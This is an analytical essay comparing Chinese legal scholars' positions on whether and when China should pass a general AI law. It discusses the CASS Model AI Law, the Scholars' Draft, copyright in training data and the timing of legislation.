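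Zhi's wish to protect intellectual property does not settle the question either, because Zhi also wants to adapt intellectual property rules to AI and remove obstacles to development. A legislature could compromise by letting developers train without individual permission but requiring them to pay into a fund for authors. This would fit Zhi's call for rules on sharing the income from data, though Zhi does not propose it. Voluntary licences would also fit that call, and would give authors more control and developers less data than the fund would.

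Novelists can still sue over what a model produces, but they have to show that the model generated the text and that it is substantially similar to their book. Li Jian, the head of the court's intellectual property division, told China Youth Daily (*最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, 2026) that a developer who denies infringement must then provide evidence of where its training data came from and how it trained the model. Developers therefore have good reason to keep records now, even though they don't yet know whether the training itself is legal.

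### Does the formula decide anything?

The copyright case supports a common complaint that the "development and security" formula cannot settle conflicts because it does not rank its goals. People can accept the formula and still disagree about the novels. Wang Yi argues that Chinese AI legislation has long been stuck trying to balance efficiency, security and innovation, and that choosing among values will not solve the problem.

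Zhi could answer that the formula still rules out extreme positions, such as banning every system until its maker proves it safe or exempting AI companies from ordinary law. Zhi's version also adds an order to the formula, starting with a minimum level of safety and then giving priority to development. Xu and Zhang describe a similar order, in which the law mainly encourages industry but must not let technology harm core social values, ethical principles or national security.

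I find this answer only partly convincing on security, because a minimum is useful only if lawmakers know where it lies.

Zhi finds it in existing law. This works for stolen medical records but not for the novels, because lawyers disagree about what existing law allows in that case.

The opposite complaint is that talk of security leads to too much regulation. Sun Xiaoxia, of Zhejiang University, thinks "risk anxiety" should not drive China's AI law. Sun argues that people tend to imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all happening together, although this is much less likely than any one happening alone. Xu and Zhang fear that treating everything as a security matter would hold back Chinese companies while they are still trying to catch up with American ones.

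Sun is right about the probabilities, but regulators also have to consider the chance that at least one of the dangers occurs. If three independent risks each have a 10% chance, the chance of all three is 0.1%, while the chance of at least one is about 27%. This supports dealing with each risk separately, as Zhi's field-by-field approach would, but it doesn't justify worrying less overall. Security rules can also help the industry. Dai Xin, the other interviewee, argues that social protections maintain public trust in AI and support for it.

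The complaint about overregulation also has limited force against Zhi, who wants most new legislation to remove obstacles. It applies best to the plan to put filing and assessment duties into higher-level law, and mainly if lawmakers also extended those duties to many more companies. Zhi does not ask for that extension in the interview.

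## How Zhi's view compares with those of other Chinese legal scholars

One of the two main academic drafts of a general AI law comes from Zhi's institute. Zhou Hui, a deputy head of the network and information law section at the CASS Institute of Law, led the team that published the Model AI Law in August 2023, two months after the State Council first listed a draft AI law. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum of specialists on Chinese technology policy, reports that the drafters offered the model law as a reference for lawmakers and expected to revise it.

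### The Model AI Law

The draft's main tool is a negative list of AI products and services that nobody may develop or offer without a permit. Under the English text, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a new National AI Office would write and update the list. The office would consider how important a system is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or misused it.

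An applicant for a permit would have to be a legal person established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would also need qualified safety staff, an ethics review system and an emergency plan, among other things. The office would check the papers within 10 working days and then have 45 days to decide, or 55 with an extension. It could suspend the permit after a major security incident and revoke it if the problems continued.

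Providers of products not on the list would only have to file them with the authorities. Version 2.0, which Zhou Hui described in the 2024 symposium, limits this duty to providers with more than a certain number of users. Groups that only do research and development don't have to file either, as long as their work is not on the list. Version 2.0 also offers tax credits for spending on safety and reduces liability for people who release AI free and open-source.

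The Model AI Law would control the riskiest systems much more tightly than Zhi's proposals, which rely on filing and safety assessments and do not require permits. How much more tightly depends on the list, and the first version does not specify how the office would develop it, as Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI pointed out in the DigiChina forum.

A developer on the list would need a new permit whenever technical improvements changed the risks of its system. The time limits of ten working days and 45 days add up to about two months, so a company that produced a significantly stronger model every two months would always be waiting for approval of its latest one. Permits are meant to cause that delay when a model could do serious harm, but a badly drawn list would also impose it on harmless products.

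Zhou Hui supports legislating mainly because China's existing AI rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy, which limits both what they can cover and what regulators can do under them. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), gives an example. The 2023 measures on generative AI forbid providers from infringing intellectual property rights when they train models. Because the measures are only a departmental rule, a court can use them to decide how careful a provider should have been, but not as the direct legal basis for finding that it infringed copyright.

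Zhi's plan to move filing and assessment rules into higher law would meet part of this complaint without a general law. Zhou wants a general law partly to put one authority in charge, so that several agencies don't regulate the same thing. Doing this field by field is harder, since a ministry cannot give itself authority over other ministries. But seven departments issued the generative AI measures jointly, and the State Council could probably name a lead regulator without a statute.

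### Other views within CASS

Wang Yi, also at the Institute of Law, published an article in May 2026 that comes close to arguing directly against Zhi's sequence, although it appeared before Zhi's interview. Wang accepts that legislating step by step or field by field allows quick responses to new technology, but says it also produces rules that overlap, define the same terms differently and contradict one another. Wang would therefore merge the scattered rules into a dedicated AI law whose stated purpose is to build a trustworthy order for using AI.

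Wang gives no examples of the clashing definitions, but the complaint about overlap has some independent support. Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in the symposium that companies commonly struggled to understand how the evaluation of large models relates to the ethics review of technology, and that the two partly duplicated each other.

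Wang also has a reply to Zhi's worry that a general law would contain only empty principles. Wang thinks the law should be abstract and set minimum requirements that would not need rewriting each time the technology changed, such as a basic standard of explanation for algorithmic decisions and a ban on discrimination. Regulators would add the details and update them. For instance, high-risk algorithms would have to be filed and undergo a real examination of their fairness and safety, while ordinary ones could be filed after launch.

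Trust is a less convincing foundation for the law than Wang suggests. Alongside technical safety, Wang would have regulators measure trust with surveys, outside assessments and complaint data, and supervise highly trusted companies more lightly. Wang notes that people may distrust a technically safe system, but they may also trust an unsafe one. A friendly medical chatbot that gives bad advice could do well in a survey, and regulators might then supervise its maker too lightly.

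A third CASS scholar, Zhou Hanhua, is closer to Zhi on the form of legislation. *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (Zhou Hanhua, 2024) recommends making, amending, repealing and reinterpreting provisions across different branches of law. Zhou argues that China should take small, quick steps and avoid one-size-fits-all legislation, because the damage it causes might be hard to undo.

Yet Zhou Hanhua is more critical than Zhi of the rules China already has. Zhou Hanhua argues that China has partly treated AI as a matter of controlling online content, an approach that suits AI badly, and wants the government to remove provisions that hold AI back. The departmental rules that Zhi praises all regulate content to some extent. The two scholars therefore both favour small steps but disagree about whether the steps so far went in the right direction.

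CASS has no single position. Its scholars have produced a full draft statute, an argument for a different statute and two arguments for starting with smaller changes, so Zhi's interview should not be read as the academy's view.

### The Scholars' Draft

The rival draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), appeared in March 2024. It lists seven drafters from six universities and Cheng Ying's academy, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law.

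In their opening articles, the Model AI Law begins with regulating the development and use of AI, while the Scholars' Draft begins with promoting innovation and the healthy growth of the industry. The Scholars' Draft has a long chapter on development, covering computing power, public data, open-source software and insurance, followed by a chapter on users' rights. If an AI decision seriously affected a person's interests, they could demand an explanation, reject the decision if AI alone had made it, and ask for a new one with human involvement.

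The draft also takes a position on copyright, an issue the Supreme People's Court has left open. Under Article 24, a developer could train a model on other people's copyrighted data without permission or payment if the purpose differed from the original one and the training neither affected normal use of the work nor unreasonably harmed the owner. The developer would have to display the source conspicuously. This would create a statutory test, although novelists and AI companies would still disagree over what counts as unreasonable harm.

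The drafters propose stricter supervision for "critical AI" instead of a negative list. In the symposium, Zhang Linghan defines this as AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that strongly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. Developers of critical AI would have extra duties to assess and disclose risks and prepare for emergencies. Scientific research and free open-source AI would be exempt from the law, and companies that complied with it could avoid some administrative and criminal liability.

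The drafters differ on whether to stress development or security. Zhang Linghan repeats an official line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Yang Jianjun calls security the precondition for AI's long-term development and wants the law to prevent uses such as scoring people's social conduct or monitoring their emotions at work and school. Both are leading drafters of the same text, so a scholar's emphasis on development or security seems to be a poor guide to whether they want a general law.

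The drafters' view of how to divide issues between an AI law and other laws is closer to Zhi's than their long draft suggests. Cheng Ying says the AI law should be broad rather than detailed, and would leave road tests for self-driving cars and liability for medical AI to industry legislation. Zheng Zhifeng, another drafter, says that no single AI law can solve all the industry's problems. Zheng would leave gaps in the law where scholars and lawmakers have not agreed, as on property rights in data, and have it refer to later laws that will fill them.

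But the draft has more than 90 articles, and Zheng notes that it singles out nine special uses of AI, including medicine, news and the courts. This detail counters the charge of emptiness, but it makes the draft much less modest than the drafters' advice to legislate in broad terms would suggest.

### Zhang Linghan in 2024 and 2026

Zhang Linghan is the most interesting scholar to compare with Zhi, because Zhang's emphasis seems to have changed. In the 2024 article, Zhang wanted a law of general provisions that aimed to promote development. Zhang (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, an opinion piece for China Daily's global edition, praises China for responding rapidly to concrete problems. Zhang describes this approach as problem-driven, focused on applications and built up one rule at a time, and suggests that good governance may depend less on a "unified grand design".

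Zhang's account is very close to Zhi's, including the order of events. Zhang calls the present approach part of a transition towards a more comprehensive, higher-level legal framework. He says the word "interim" in the title of the generative AI measures leaves room for a fuller AI law "as the technology matures". Zhi describes the same moment as "when conditions are ripe".

The 2026 piece does not show that Zhang has given up on the law, because it explains China's practice to foreign readers and does not advise the legislature on timing. Small rules are also compatible with a law of general provisions. Zhang still differs from Zhi in having helped write a complete statute before the technology had matured. That implies lawmakers already knew enough in 2024 to start on one, whereas Zhi's three conditions imply that they may need to learn more.

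### Frameworks, basic laws and small steps

Yang Mohan recommended the same sequence before Zhi did, in *人工智能法律关系挑战与制度调整* (2024). Yang, who studied a wave of AI laws in American states, advised China to pass dispersed legislation first and then a dedicated law.

Mei Xiaying of the University of International Business and Economics agrees that China is not yet fully ready for a comprehensive AI law, but for partly different reasons. *人工智能立法的基本问题* (Mei Xiaying, 2025) argues that lawyers have not finished changing how they think about AI legislation, and that a unified law in a new field needs to be novel and systematic. Mei would build it on two ideas, deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between people and machines. Zhi's conditions mostly require lawmakers to gather facts about technology, industry and regulation, while Mei's also require legal theorists to settle on concepts. More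 court cases and local laws would not necessarily help the theorists do that.

Dai Xin wants legislation to centre on a top-level framework with two layers. The first would direct everyone in the industry towards important social values and rights. The second would set out who has the power to make each kind of decision and what procedure they must follow. Dai does not say when China should pass such legislation, or whether it should be one statute. But the second layer shows how a short law could still have substance. For example, a provision could name the body that decides whether a medical AI may go on sale. Hospitals and developers would then know whom to ask, even if the provision contained no technical detail about medicine.

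Hu Ming and Hong Tao of Zhejiang University go further. In *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开* (2024), they say scholars should stop asking whether to legislate and ask how. They compare the unified laws of the EU and Canada with the dispersed rules of the United States and Britain, and propose that China combine the two approaches in a basic AI law supplemented by one law on promoting the industry and another on technical standards. Like Wang Yi, they blame overlapping rules on the lack of a general law, and they call such a law urgent.

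Their law school and three other institutes released another expert draft this October. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the Zhejiang University draft protects users' rights while responding to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. The Zhejiang scholars see a general law as a way to remove such institutional obstacles. Zhi also wants to remove obstacles of this kind, but would first use special rules.

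Shi Jianzhong, a vice-president of Zhang Linghan's university and a senior government adviser, also wants legislation, but it is less clear in what form. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reports that Shi called in Legal Daily for progress on legislation to promote AI's healthy development. That is also the official phrase, and it could describe either a single law or a package.

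Yao Xu is the most sceptical of the group about a general law. In the Southern People Weekly interview, Yao says enacting an all-encompassing law is "by no means the best path" and prefers quick adjustments to existing rules. Unlike Zhi, Yao does not present a unified law as the eventual goal. Zhi also wants to move the filing procedure for models into higher law, while Yao notes that nearly 800 models have completed it and thinks it is worth discussing whether to reform it. If the procedure needs reform, lawmakers should reform it before moving it into higher law.

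| Scholar | A general law now or later? | One statute or many rules? | Development and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi | Later, when conditions are ripe | Special rules first, then a unified law | Existing rules keep a minimum of safety; new ones mainly help innovation |
| Zhou Hui | Start now | A full statute, leaving room for later rules | Permits for listed AI, lighter duties for the rest |
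| Wang Yi | Wants one, but sets no date | A dedicated law of minimum requirements, with detailed rules below it | Trust should reconcile the two |
| Zhang Linghan | Proposed one in 2024; in 2026 expects a gradual transition | General provisions above targeted rules | Promote development; supervise critical AI closely |
| Hu and Hong | Urgent | A basic law with two branch laws | Separate parts for risk and for industry |
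| Yao Xu | Opposes an all-encompassing law | Quick changes to existing rules | Clear regulation can itself help innovation |

### What the scholars disagree about

Zhi does not mention either of the two main drafts in the interview, and most of the works above predate it, so this section compares positions rather than recording a debate. Procuratorate Daily reports a preliminary consensus among scholars that China should neither expect to pass one all-embracing law in a single step nor let the technology develop unchecked. Nearly everyone in the table could agree with that. It leaves open whether a modest general law should come before or after most of the special rules, and how many issues it must cover when it passes.

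Several experts described the problem of timing to the newspaper as a Collingridge dilemma, an idea from the philosophy of technology. Intervening is easy early on, when nobody can foresee the risks, but by the time the risks are clear, the technology has spread and changing course is difficult.

The case for waiting rests on the first half of the dilemma, and Yao gives a good example. Many countries modelled their privacy laws on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Yao says that by the time those laws took effect, Europe had begun to doubt parts of its own approach, but the countries that had followed it had little room left to adjust. China could make a similar mistake if it wrote categories of risky AI into a statute and later systems did not fit them. A permit system would make the mistake worse, because it could stop work that no one had yet shown to be dangerous.

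The second half of the dilemma supports legislating sooner. Each new special rule brings its own definitions and procedures, and companies then hire staff and design products around them. If Wang Yi and the Zhejiang scholars are right that the rules already overlap, Zhi's method is adding to what the eventual law will have to reconcile.

These arguments apply to different parts of a law. Lawmakers have good reason to wait before listing dangerous systems in a statute, because they will know more about those systems later. They have less reason to wait before choosing a lead regulator or agreeing on who counts as a "provider", since delay mainly lets more conflicting answers build up. The Model AI Law partly follows this division, as it would fix the regulator and the procedure in the statute and leave the negative list to be updated.

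Drafting a law early is also much less risky than passing one early. A government office asked a CASS team that included Zhou Hanhua to work on personal information, and the team produced a draft law in 2005. The project then stalled for years. According to the DigiChina forum, technology and law had changed so much by the time officials resumed it in the late 2010s that little of the 2005 text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

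Zhi could fairly cite this as a warning, since a statute passed in 2005 would soon have needed major revision. Supporters of early legislation could reply that China went another 16 years without a dedicated law on personal information, and that an imperfect law might have been better than none. The drafts of 2023 and 2024 could also become outdated. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes one updated academic proposal that already added recommendations on training open-source models and on AI in medicine and finance. But revising an unofficial draft takes little effort, and it can expose gaps and contradictions in the existing rules before the legislature has to vote.
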